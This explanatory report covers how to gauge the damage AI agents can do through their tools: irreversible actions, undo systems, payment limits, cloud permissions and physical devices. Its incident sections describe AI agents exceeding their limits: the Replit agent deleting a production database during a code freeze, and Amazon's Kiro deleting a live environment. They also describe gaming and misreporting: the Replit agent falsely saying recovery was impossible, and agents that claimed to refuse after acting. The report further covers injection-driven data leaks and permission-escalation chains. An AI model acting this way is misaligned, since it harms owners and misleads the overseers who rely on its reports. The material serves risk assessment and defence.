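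The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. In the three workflows whose servers supported keys, the agents created no duplicates and recovered every time. Overall, however, keys reduced duplicates only to 45.42% of trials, because six of the twelve servers could not recognise a repeat. An assessor therefore needs to know both whether the agent sends keys and whether the server acts on them. Keys also cannot recover a payment that was wrong in the first place.

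Checking the account before trying again is not always enough. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that the first request may still be in progress when the agent looks. It also warns that a final state can look correct even when an extra irreversible action has occurred. For instance, a customer's record might show one renewal although she received two confirmation emails.

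### Which earlier states remain reachable

Some research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, treats reversibility mathematically. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to discourage damage that an agent's designers did not think to forbid. For example, an agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly might knock over a vase. A ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase, but it would also stop an agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The method instead subtracts a penalty from the reward, so the agent can still do something irreversible when the task is worth it.

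The penalty depends on reachability. For two states x and y, R(x; y) is the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and 0 < γ ≤ 1. If γ is below 1, R is lower for states that take longer to reach. R equals the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y when γ is 1.

A simple penalty would be 1 − R(c; b), where c is the current state and b is a baseline state for comparison, such as the one in which the agent started. But this gives the maximum penalty of 1 for any permanent change, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead considers every possible state s, measures how much harder it has become to reach, and takes the average over all n states:

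(1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*c*; *s*), 0).

Suppose there are two vases and γ is 1. There are four states: both intact, only the left intact, only the right intact, and neither intact. With both intact, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks the left vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the four states, and the penalty is 0.75.

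The formula gives two broken vases a higher penalty than one, but the penalty doesn't track damage closely. With a hundred vases, breaking the first still adds 0.5, and the penalty reaches 0.999 after ten, so breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others and suggest weighting them accordingly. The formula would then account for consequences, but someone would have to supply the weights.

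In one of the small simulated worlds used to test the penalties, an agent had to move a box out of its way. Agents with the simple penalty pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and kept it movable. The baseline also mattered. When the penalty compared the present with the starting state, agents with relative reachability took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it was irreversible. They no longer had this incentive when the penalty compared the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

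Later work kept the idea but changed what the agent must preserve. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), it is the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, which includes relative reachability as a special case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) continued this work. The review *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes a 2020 extension that scores how well the agent could still solve future tasks in the same environment.

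Nobody can apply the original formula directly to an agent with a mailbox and a bank account, because it requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond small grid worlds. In an office, the state would also include what other people know. An assessor can still use the idea behind the formula by asking which earlier states the owner could return to after the worst call an integration permits.

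### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions in real use. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that developers made through its public API. Its own model, Claude, classified each call from its context, including the preceding conversation. About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible actions.

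The post explains "irreversible" with a single example, sending an email to a customer, and refers readers to an appendix for precise definitions. The example suggests that the category includes effects the owner can no longer control, as well as lost data. Claude had to judge reversibility from the context of each call, where a command to delete a table looks the same whether or not the company has a backup. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from tests, and its privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

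Waghmare and Sufi rated a much higher share, 21.5%, as R4, but that is a share of the available tools rather than of the calls agents made.

Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, agents that make many calls have more influence on the result. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, and Anthropic warns that work with repeated file edits is overrepresented. These edits are usually easy to undo because most programmers keep earlier versions of their code.

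The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher than the 0.8% share of calls that are irreversible. Suppose an agent makes 199 searches and edits to organise a conference and then emails the invitations in one call. Every conference it organises involves an irreversible action, even though only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible. If irreversible calls occurred independently at a rate of 0.8%, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The real chance is probably different, because these calls are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work. Anthropic can't calculate the real chance from this sample because it can't reliably link separate API requests into a session.

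Judging calls individually also misses harm that builds up over many reversible steps. For example, an agent that merges duplicate customer records might get three wrong every day. Staff could easily separate any of those pairs the same afternoon. After three months, though, there would be more than 200 wrong merges, the oldest backups would have expired, and staff would have added notes and invoices to the combined records. Separating them might then take weeks, and some orders may have gone to the wrong address. A classifier that looked only at individual calls would have correctly labeled each merge as reversible when the agent made it.

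The order of calls can also matter. Fetching a web page is normally harmless, but an agent that has read private data could send it to an outsider by including it in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore raises a fetch to R4 after the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded tests in which attackers had manipulated an agent, and identified the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. Their software would have paused for approval before all 29 actions, while a simple rule based on reading and writing would have paused before 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule. All of the improvement came from treating web fetches as possible leaks, so it may not extend to attacks that use other routes.

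### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building software with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted his production database, which held live data, during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing.

When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, the agent said that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his post reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and recovered his data, as the software engineer Vanlightly recounts. Fortune (2025) reported that he had recovered it manually, but Lemkin credited the rollback in his own post. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit's spokesperson similarly attributed the recovery to the service's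 checkpoints, which are saved earlier versions of a project.

Users could already read in Replit's introductory guide, quoted by The Stack, that returning an app to a previous checkpoint would also reverse changes to the database. The spokesperson said the agent's false statement was a hallucination and that Replit had since made the agent search the documentation for this kind of information.

The deletion was therefore destructive but reversible. Lemkin could undo it himself, and he reported success about a day after announcing the loss. According to the guide, however, a rollback discards all changes made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started over without trying a rollback, the loss could have become permanent. Some press reports accepted the agent's claim. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database,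 Then Denies It* states that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, although it also quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had backups.

Agents' reports can also be falsely reassuring. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when they should not act, found cases where agents carried out irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused. An agent's account is poor evidence of what it did or whether anyone can undo it, so an assessor should look for a recovery procedure that somebody has tried.

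According to Fortune, Replit responded by separating development and production databases, improving its rollback systems and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation and the planning mode limit what the agent may do, while better rollback makes its mistakes easier to reverse.

### Undo systems and their limits

Several companies and research groups are building software to reverse agents' mistakes. Rubrik, a security company, released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that saves copies of files, databases, settings and code, and can restore them after an agent makes an unwanted change. Rubrik's general manager for AI told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo.

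Even inside those systems, restoring a snapshot can erase good work along with the mistake. *EvoUndo* (2026), a study of agents that modify their own software, tested whether a program could undo one change while keeping a valid later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 trials. Recovery programs written by a language model succeeded in 81.0% of trials when the two changes affected different parts of the software, and in 43.7% when they affected the same part. The best option, when available, was to save only the values that a change was about to affect, which requires knowing in advance exactly which values those are.

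Waghmare and Sufi found a similar pattern with text files. A merge procedure could remove an agent's edit and keep a colleague's later work if the two were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the procedure left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict. An agent's edits are therefore easier to undo quickly in a private folder than in a document that a team is editing.

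Restoring the agent itself can cause further errors. If a crash sends an agent back to a checkpoint from before it paid an invoice, it has no memory of the payment and may pay again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment together, and keeps information from earlier attempts for the agent to use when it continues. The system can't reverse a payment that a bank has already made. ACRFence, a system covered in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), addresses the problem by logging outside effects and checking the log after restoring a checkpoint. But someone first has to identify which effects are irreversible.

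For actions on outside services, designers have borrowed the saga, a method database researchers introduced in 1987. It pairs each step of a long transaction with another that compensates for it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a visa appointment, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating steps when it plans the work, while STRATUS uses a separate undo agent that lists completed actions and reverses them when necessary.

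Few of these methods have reached the software people use. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) surveyed 38 agent products and frameworks and 12 research systems. Among the products and frameworks, 37 offered human approval and 37 offered sandboxing, but none offered saga-style compensation. Three of the research systems had tested compensation for effects on outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory over long periods, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works and says that reversing effects such as payments is even rarer.

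*Revisable by Design* argues that once an agent has taken an action with no exact inverse, no planning method can avoid the work of correcting it. A more capable model might make fewer such mistakes, but making them easier to correct requires changing the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function or postponing irreversible steps. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent could overwrite good job records. A consultant added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary area and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake before it affects anyone's pay. A mail integration could similarly hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, which would help only if someone checked them within that time.

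## The ability to make payments

An agent's role in a payment can range from checking whether a bill is due to sending the money. Labels such as "read-only" and "destructive" reveal little about this role, since a tool that transfers money doesn't delete anything. Stein gave payments a separate scale in the survey of public MCP servers.

### Five levels of control

A language model assigned each server to one of five levels based on its documentation. The servers named below are examples from Stein's instructions to the model.

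| Level | What the server lets an agent do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific to payments | Desktop Commander, which runs commands and controls the mouse and keyboard |
| 1 | Read payment information | asher-mcp, which shows balances and past transactions from the user's bank accounts |
| 2 | Create a request or link that someone else must act on | A tool that sends a freelancer's client a link for paying an invoice |
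| 3 | Pay through a third party | A tool that sends money through PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly | base-mcp, which sends cryptocurrency using the private key to the user's wallet |

The scale ranks how much control the agent has over carrying out a payment, regardless of how much money is at risk. An agent with a level 4 wallet that holds $20 can lose only $20, while an agent connected to a company's PayPal account at level 3 might lose $50,000. Stein also had the model list each payment tool's inputs, such as an amount and a recipient's address. But an "amount" input shows only that the caller supplies a figure, not the maximum allowed.

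A low level doesn't rule out financial harm, either. An agent that can only create payment links could send false invoices to 500 customers, and some of them would probably pay.

These levels measure privilege, although Stein calls them "autonomy" levels. The owner of a level 4 wallet may have set the agent software to ask her before every transfer, and that setting wouldn't appear in the server's documentation.

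Level 0 includes some servers that an agent could use to pay. For example, an agent can use Desktop Commander to open a shop's website and buy something with a card saved in the browser. The model also assigned level 0 when it had too little information. In one of Stein's examples, the documentation for a collection of servers describes no tools, and the model is told to assume that the collection is not for payments.

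### From 47 servers to 1,578

Stein counted 47 payment servers in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, about 8% of all the servers in the survey. This 34-fold increase is close to the 36-fold growth in the total number of public tools over the same period. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payment servers became more common mainly because MCP servers of every kind did.

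It is unclear which levels the 1,578 includes, because the paper's text never lists them. The text describes servers "with payment execution capabilities", which should mean levels 3 and 4, but the caption of the accompanying graph describes servers with "any tools for payments", which could include level 2 and perhaps level 1.

Each reading has some evidence behind it. In its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, sorted more than 1,000 finance servers on a different five-level scale and called only the top two levels "execution-capable", which favours the narrow reading. But according to its caption, the graph divides the servers by autonomy level, and this is the wording of the full scale, which favours the broad reading. It is safest to treat 1,578 as an upper limit on the number of servers that Stein's method could have found able to execute payments.

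Six people checked the classification and agreed with the model 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If both figures describe the same comparison, the agreement expected by chance was about 71%, so the observed agreement was only about 12 percentage points higher. Chance agreement is high when most items belong to one category, as they probably did here, since most servers have nothing to do with payments.

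Even a low error rate could distort the count. If the model mistook 3% of the roughly 18,000 servers without payment functions for payment servers, about 540 of the 1,578 servers counted would be false positives. Stein doesn't report how often the model made this mistake, as opposed to confusing two neighbouring levels.

Stein's website summary gives 46 servers in January 2025 and more than 1,200 in January 2026. It is probably based on earlier data, so the gap between 1,200 and 1,578 doesn't show that developers published over 300 payment servers in a month. According to the summary, many of the tools are for cryptocurrency.

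The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives better evidence that the kind of access is changing. A growing share of the finance servers published between December 2024 and July 2025 could execute transactions, with the sharpest rise between June and July. But AISI did not check whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed.

### What the Bank of England wants to know

Stein's payment count was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities. One concern for the regulators is that agents could make more payments by methods with less oversight and fewer ways to reverse a mistake, such as cryptocurrency. Public tools can be an early sign of this. An MCP wallet for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. Stein notes that surveys of financial companies had not yet recorded wallets for agents.

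Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to a parliamentary committee in April that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had found no evidence that financial companies were using agents in a way that threatened the whole financial system, but expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Financial Policy Committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

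In June, Breeden returned to payments in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers. She said that relying on a person to oversee every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

The Bank can't work out from a count of servers how many payments agents make. Agustin Huerta, an executive at the technology company Globant, said in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that few organisations give agents much freedom to act, and that most agents retrieve records and draft summaries. Stein suggests that future monitoring should measure agents' share of all transactions, and whether their payments cluster in particular markets or at particular times. Clustering matters because thousands of agents making modest withdrawals at once could drain a bank.

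### What a user can allow an agent to spend

*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, divides the new payment systems by whether they help with communication between agents, the payment itself, proof of identity, or settlement. The details that matter for judging an agent's reach are what the user can limit, such as the amount, the seller and the time allowed, and what record there is of her consent.

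The Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, puts the limits in a payment token. The agent's operator sends the customer's card details and a set of limits to the seller's payment company, which returns a token that the seller can use to charge the card within those limits. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, each token works only once. This should prevent a double charge if the agent loses the confirmation and tries again, unless it gets a second token.

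The sample request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* names one seller and one checkout session, gives an expiry time, and sets a maximum of 10,000 with the currency listed as US dollars. The payments company Adyen explains in its documentation for the protocol that the amount is in cents, so the limit is $100. Reading it as $10,000 would overstate the possible loss a hundredfold.

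Payment companies don't all support the same checks. Worldpay's version handles only card payments by customers without an account, and it doesn't offer 3DS, in which the cardholder's bank verifies her identity. The limits in the token still apply, but there is less evidence that the cardholder herself approved the purchase.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, focuses on evidence that a user authorized an agent to make a particular purchase. According to its documentation, existing payment systems can't establish this because they assume a person is clicking "buy". AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the agent may buy and pay. The seller receives a checkout mandate covering the purchase, and the companies that handle the money receive a payment mandate covering the payment.

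If the user is present, she sees the final purchase and signs for it. If she is away, she signs a set of constraints beforehand. The agent later finds a purchase, signs it with its own key and submits it with the signed constraints. The companies involved then check the purchase against those constraints. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task. The agent can't try a second purchase under the same mandate unless it has received a rejection for the first.

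AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The user's consent screen can't rely on a language model, and ordinary, predictable code must carry out every check. These precautions stop an agent from forging consent, but they don't ensure that the user's constraints are sensible. AP2's documentation includes a sample intent mandate, a type from an earlier version, that reads "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". It sets an expiry time and requires that the shoes be refundable, but it names no seller and sets no maximum price, so a $900 pair would satisfy it.

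x402, a protocol introduced by Coinbase in 2025, is designed for payments between programs. When an agent requests a paid web page or service, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request. The signature fixes the amount, the recipient and a time limit, but it proves only that someone with the wallet's key approved the payment. Any overall budget has to come from the wallet or the agent software.

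Visa and Mastercard also let agents buy things for cardholders. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, warned in IT Brew that people will grant agents permissions to solve one problem and then forget to revoke them. He wants banks and other providers to make an agent's access expire automatically.

### The same $100 mistake by three methods

Suppose a woman asks her agent to pay a plumber $100, and the agent instead pays a company with a similar name. Her chances of recovering the money depend heavily on how the agent paid.

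| Method | Who can return the money | How long she has |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The company, or the card issuer through a chargeback | Often about 120 days under card network rules; US law gives 60 days from the statement for billing errors |
| Instant bank transfer | Usually only the recipient, though her bank can ask the recipient's bank for help | The transfer is final within seconds; a request for its return should go out as soon as possible |
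| Cryptocurrency | Only whoever controls the receiving wallet | No deadline, but also no procedure for forcing a return |

If she paid by card, she can ask the company for a refund and, if it refuses, dispute the charge with her card issuer. She has a good case because the company did no work for her. Her case would be weaker if the agent had bought the wrong shoes from an honest shop, because the shop would have delivered what the agent ordered, and she would depend on its returns policy. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the seller and its payment company remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks, so paying through an agent doesn't create a separate refund process.

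Instant transfers have no equivalent of a chargeback for a simple mistake. British rules introduced in October 2024 require banks to reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, but the rules don't cover paying the wrong company by accident. Banks could also deduct up to £100 from a claim, which is more than the whole loss here. It is less clear how the rules apply when a fraudster tricks the agent rather than its owner.

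Once a cryptocurrency payment is confirmed, the payer depends on the recipient to return the money, and may be unable to identify the recipient. Issuers of some dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can freeze them in a wallet, but this doesn't return the money to the payer. Escrow would protect the payer better, because a third party or a program holds the money until the work is done.

Stein's scale only partly reflects these differences. The cryptocurrency payment belongs at level 4, but the card payment and the bank transfer could both be at level 3 if the agent made them through another company's service. Of those two, only the card payment comes with a right to dispute the charge.

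Giving an agent access to her account may also weaken an owner's protection against transfers she didn't want. US rules on electronic transfers generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to her account, unless she had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make transfers. The rules refer to people, and how they apply to software agents is unsettled. An AP2 mandate could support the owner's case if the agent exceeded her constraints, but it could support the seller's if she had signed something as vague as the request for red shoes. AP2 specifies how to verify mandates and receipts as evidence, but leaves others to resolve disputes.

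### The same tool with different spending limits

A spending cap can greatly reduce the possible loss without changing the tool. Suppose a small company gives its agent a tool that can pay anyone from an account containing $20,000. The agent starts paying false invoices, and someone stops it on the third day.

| Limit on the agent | Most it could lose |
|---|---|
| None | $20,000 |
| $100 per payment | $20,000, in 200 payments |
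| $100 per payment and $300 per day | $900 |
| One single-use token for up to $100 | $100 |

The tool would be at the same level on Stein's scale in every row. More generally, if nobody adds money to the account, the greatest possible loss is

min(*B*, *c* × *n*, *d* × *t*),

where *B* is the account balance, *c* the cap per payment, *n* the number of payments the agent can make before someone stops it, *d* the daily cap, and *t* the number of days on which it can pay. A cap per payment offers little protection by itself because a program can make hundreds of payments in a few minutes. A daily cap also allows more than it seems to if it resets at midnight. An agent that starts at 11:55 p.m. could spend $600 in ten minutes.

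The formula covers only the money the agent sends. If the agent pays the wrong landlord, the company may also owe a late fee. The cap also applies to legitimate bills, so an agent limited to $100 can't pay one for $140 without asking someone.

These figures hold only if the agent can't get around the cap. An instruction such as "never spend more than $100" is weak protection, because the agent may misunderstand it or follow a stranger's instructions instead. A limit enforced by the bank or payment company is much stronger, but the agent might still have another way to pay, such as a browser with a saved company card. A separate account with only $300 in it limits the loss from that account however the agent reaches it, provided the account has no overdraft and doesn't refill automatically.

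Caps also need an end date. If the company's income keeps refilling the account and nobody notices the false invoices, a limit of $300 a day allows $109,500 in losses over a year. If the permission expires after a week, the most the agent can lose is $2,100.

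## Control of computing infrastructure and physical equipment

Computing infrastructure consists of the shared systems that other software runs on, such as servers, databases, networks and login services. It needs its own grade because one command can stop every service that depends on a system, and because some permissions let their holder create further permissions. A spending cap limits how much a payment agent can lose, but no similar figure can be given for permission to delete a server, because the loss depends on what else uses that server.

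Physical equipment is also hard to grade because how badly a motor can injure someone depends on the machine and the room it stands in, and a tool's description rarely mentions either.

### One command and everything that depends on it

In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025). Amazon traced the fault to automation software that had left one internet address entry empty. The entry was for DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia, so programs and the other Amazon services that relied on DynamoDB could no longer find it. The October disruption lasted 15 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

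An assessor can estimate how many services one command could stop by listing the services that need the affected system, then the services that need those, and so on. Suppose a company runs a login service, a shop, a warehouse program and a page with the lunch menu. The shop and the warehouse program need the login service, and these are the only dependencies. The command to switch off a service looks the same for all four, but switching off the menu page stops one service, while switching off the login service stops three.

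Such lists are often incomplete because companies don't know everything that relies on them. *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage* (Soper and Gillum, 2021) describes how an automated program at AWS set off failures that reached Disney parks, ticket sales and robot vacuum cleaners. An engineer working on Amazon's network would have been unlikely to know beforehand that the vacuum cleaners depended on it.

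### Permissions that create permissions

Suppose an agent is allowed to create and run small programs in a company's AWS account but not to access its databases. AWS lets each program run under a role, which is a named set of permissions. The company has a maintenance role that can delete databases, and the agent has permission to assign that role to programs. The agent can therefore delete the databases by writing a program that does so and running it under the maintenance role.

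An assessor has to follow such steps until they add nothing new. If *P*₀ is the set of permissions the agent starts with, and *G*(*P*) is everything that a holder of the set *P* could obtain in one step, then

*Pₖ*₊₁ = *Pₖ* ∪ *G*(*Pₖ*),

and the agent's reach is the set at which *P* stops growing. In the example, *P*₀ lets the agent create programs, run them and assign the role. *P*₁ adds everything the maintenance role can do. If that includes resetting passwords, *P*₂ may add everything the company's administrators can do, unless their accounts also require a second proof of identity.

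This calculation isn't possible for every system. The computer scientists Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary set of access rules, whether someone could eventually obtain a particular right. The problem is undecidable because the rules may let people keep creating new users and files. If the users and files are fixed, a program can in principle find the answer. Free tools already search AWS accounts for chains like the one above.

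Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, normally prevents users from creating a role with permissions they don't already hold. The "escalate" permission removes this check. An agent that can edit roles and has "escalate" should get the same grade as an administrator, even if its other permissions are read-only.

### What read, change and administer permit

The table shows what three levels of access usually allow in four kinds of system. Administering a system includes controlling its contents, who has access to it, and which safeguards apply.

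| System | Read | Change | Administer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | List servers and costs, and sometimes open stored files | Start, resize or delete servers, storage and networks | Grant access, turn off activity logs, close the account |
| Production database | Look up customers' records | Add, edit or delete records | Delete whole databases, create users and give them rights |
| Software deployment | See code, past releases and build logs | Release a new version to users | Remove required reviews, replace the credentials used for releases |
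| Identity administration | List users, groups and their rights | Reset passwords, add people to groups | Create administrators, alter the sign-in rules for everyone |

Read access to a cloud account varies widely. Amazon's ready-made ViewOnlyAccess permissions mostly let the holder list what an account contains, while its ReadOnlyAccess permissions also let the holder open many stored files. An agent looking for wasted spending probably needs only ViewOnlyAccess. For changes, recording deletion separately from creation is useful because an unwanted server costs a few dollars, while a deleted network can disconnect hundreds of servers. Whether the agent can delete backups also matters, because the worst outcome is much milder if the company keeps them in a separate account that the agent can't enter.

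An agent with read access to a production database can disclose its data, and a badly written query can slow the service for every customer. An agent with permission to change records can alter all of them instead of one if it leaves out a filter. Administrative access may extend beyond the database. In PostgreSQL, a common database program, a "superuser" bypasses nearly all permission checks and can run other programs on the server that hosts the data. The agent in the Replit case deleted one application's data, but a superuser on a shared server could delete the data of every application there.

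An agent that releases software can affect machines it can't access directly. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but customers had to repair many of the machines by hand. No AI agent caused this, but one with the same release permission could do similar damage. Some companies automatically release every accepted code change, so an agent that can accept changes there can also release them.

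Changing and administering are hardest to tell apart in identity systems. Adding someone to the newsletter editors is the same operation as adding them to the administrators, so the grade should depend on the most powerful group to which the agent can add people. A mistake in the sign-in rules can also lock out the staff who would have to correct it.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China in mid-December 2025 after Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that an event had interrupted the service.

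Amazon disputes the newspaper's explanation and published its own statement the day after the report. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers the newspaper's findings and the company's replies.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What went wrong | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, stemming from a misconfigured role |
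| Permissions | Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | No second person had to approve the change, as Amazon would normally require | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Extent | A system that customers use | One service in one region, and no customer inquiries |

The two explanations are compatible. Kiro may have started the outage by choosing to delete the environment, as the newspaper's sources say, and been able to do so because the role it used was too broad, as Amazon says.

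The most important permission was therefore the right to delete Cost Explorer's live environment, which Kiro had through the engineer's role. With read-only access, Kiro could have diagnosed the problem and suggested the same remedy, but an engineer would have had to carry it out. If Kiro had been able to delete only a test copy, the same decision would not have affected customers.

Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. This is a good reason to assess the role itself, since it would have been dangerous whoever used it. It doesn't show that an engineer would have been as likely as Kiro to choose deletion. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but one outage is too little evidence to tell whether they are.

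Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. According to The Decoder, adding this safeguard only after the outage is hard to reconcile with the claim that the outage was simply a user's error. Peer review makes such an outage less likely but doesn't change what the role permits.

The damage shows only the minimum that the role could do. Amazon's statement says the event did not affect computing, storage or databases, but not whether the role could have reached them. Customers need separate accounts for AWS's Chinese regions, and a similar separation may have restricted the engineer, but the statement doesn't confirm this.

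The outage was also small because little else depends on Cost Explorer. Customers could still run their websites when they couldn't see their spending. The October outage hit a database service that many other services needed. It lasted only about two hours longer, so duration alone would make the two outages look almost equal.

According to the Financial Times, Amazon employees described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In March, the company again pointed to its own controls when discussing a different group of incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon said only one of these had involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error have a "broader impact than it should have". Internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but someone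 removed the reference before staff met to discuss them.

### Sensing, limited commands and unlimited commands

NIST's taxonomy separates tools that sense the physical world from the "physical extensions" that act on it. It is useful to divide these extensions further by whether something outside the agent limits its commands.

An agent with access only to sensors can read a thermometer or watch a camera. It can't move anything, but it can still cause harm by revealing that nobody is home or giving an operator a false temperature.

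An agent can send any command to a device with built-in limits, but the device will reject commands outside those limits. For example, a thermostat might accept only temperatures between 10 and 25 °C, so it would reject a setting of 90 °C and the room would stay at a safe temperature.

Without such limits, the agent controls the heater directly and can leave it on. An agent that sets the power of each motor in a robot arm likewise controls the arm directly if nothing else checks its speed or position.

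A limit does little to restrict an agent that can change it. ArduPilot, free software for flying drones, can keep a drone inside a virtual fence, but the fence is a setting that a connected computer can edit or switch off. An agent with permission to fly the drone and edit its settings should therefore count as having unlimited commands, even when the fence is on. A mechanical stop that keeps a robot arm from turning too far is much harder for software to remove.

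Built-in limits also cover only the dangers their designers anticipated. A laboratory robot whose arm is confined to its work surface may still mix two liquids that react violently.

### Equipment that agents already control

Home Assistant, free software for running household devices, has included an MCP server since February 2025. The server lets an agent control the devices that the owner chooses to expose, so it might be able to dim the lights without having access to the front door.

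Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described an early laboratory example, Coscientist, in *Nature* in 2023. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and write code for a liquid-handling robot and a heated shaker. When it used a wrong command for the shaker, it looked up the documentation and corrected the code. The system made the target products of two well-known reactions, although people had to move the sample plates by hand.

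Google's SayCan, from 2022, let a language model control a mobile robot only by choosing from a list of skills the robot had already learned, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. For each skill, the system multiplied the language model's estimate of how useful the skill would be for the request by a second model's estimate of how likely the robot was to succeed from its current position. The robot then performed the skill with the highest product. In a mock kitchen, the robot completed 74% of 101 tasks.

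Other robot integrations are more open. An open-source MCP server for ROS, a widely used set of programs for robots, lets an agent send messages on the channels that a robot's software makes available. On some robots, the agent can use these channels to send direct speed commands. The server works with both simulated and real robots.

In 2023, Microsoft researchers gave ChatGPT a small library of drone flight functions and had it write programs from plain-language requests. Some of the programs flew a real drone, and others carried out an industrial inspection in a simulator. Stein lists drone navigation among the few high-stakes uses for which public MCP servers already exist.

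Industrial controllers are rugged computers that run pumps, valves and heaters. Many of them use Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that in its basic form doesn't check who sent a command. Open-source MCP servers let agents read and write the values stored in Modbus controllers, which could include a furnace's target temperature. A group at Microsoft tested GPT-4 in 2023 as a controller for a building's heating and cooling, but only in simulation.

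A tool's description may not show whether it controls real or simulated equipment. ROS and ArduPilot accept the same commands in a simulator as on a physical machine, so that developers can test a program before using it. A tool called "take off" could launch a simulated drone or a real one, depending on the network address in its settings.

Stein's census gives only a rough idea of how common physical tools are. It includes a class for physical extensions and graphs how each class's share of downloads changed, but its tables don't show how many physical tools developers published. They do show the number of tools by field of work: 664 for industry and agriculture, 199 for energy, and 1,358 for transport and logistics. Together these make up about 1.3% of the total, and each field accounts for less than 1% of downloads.

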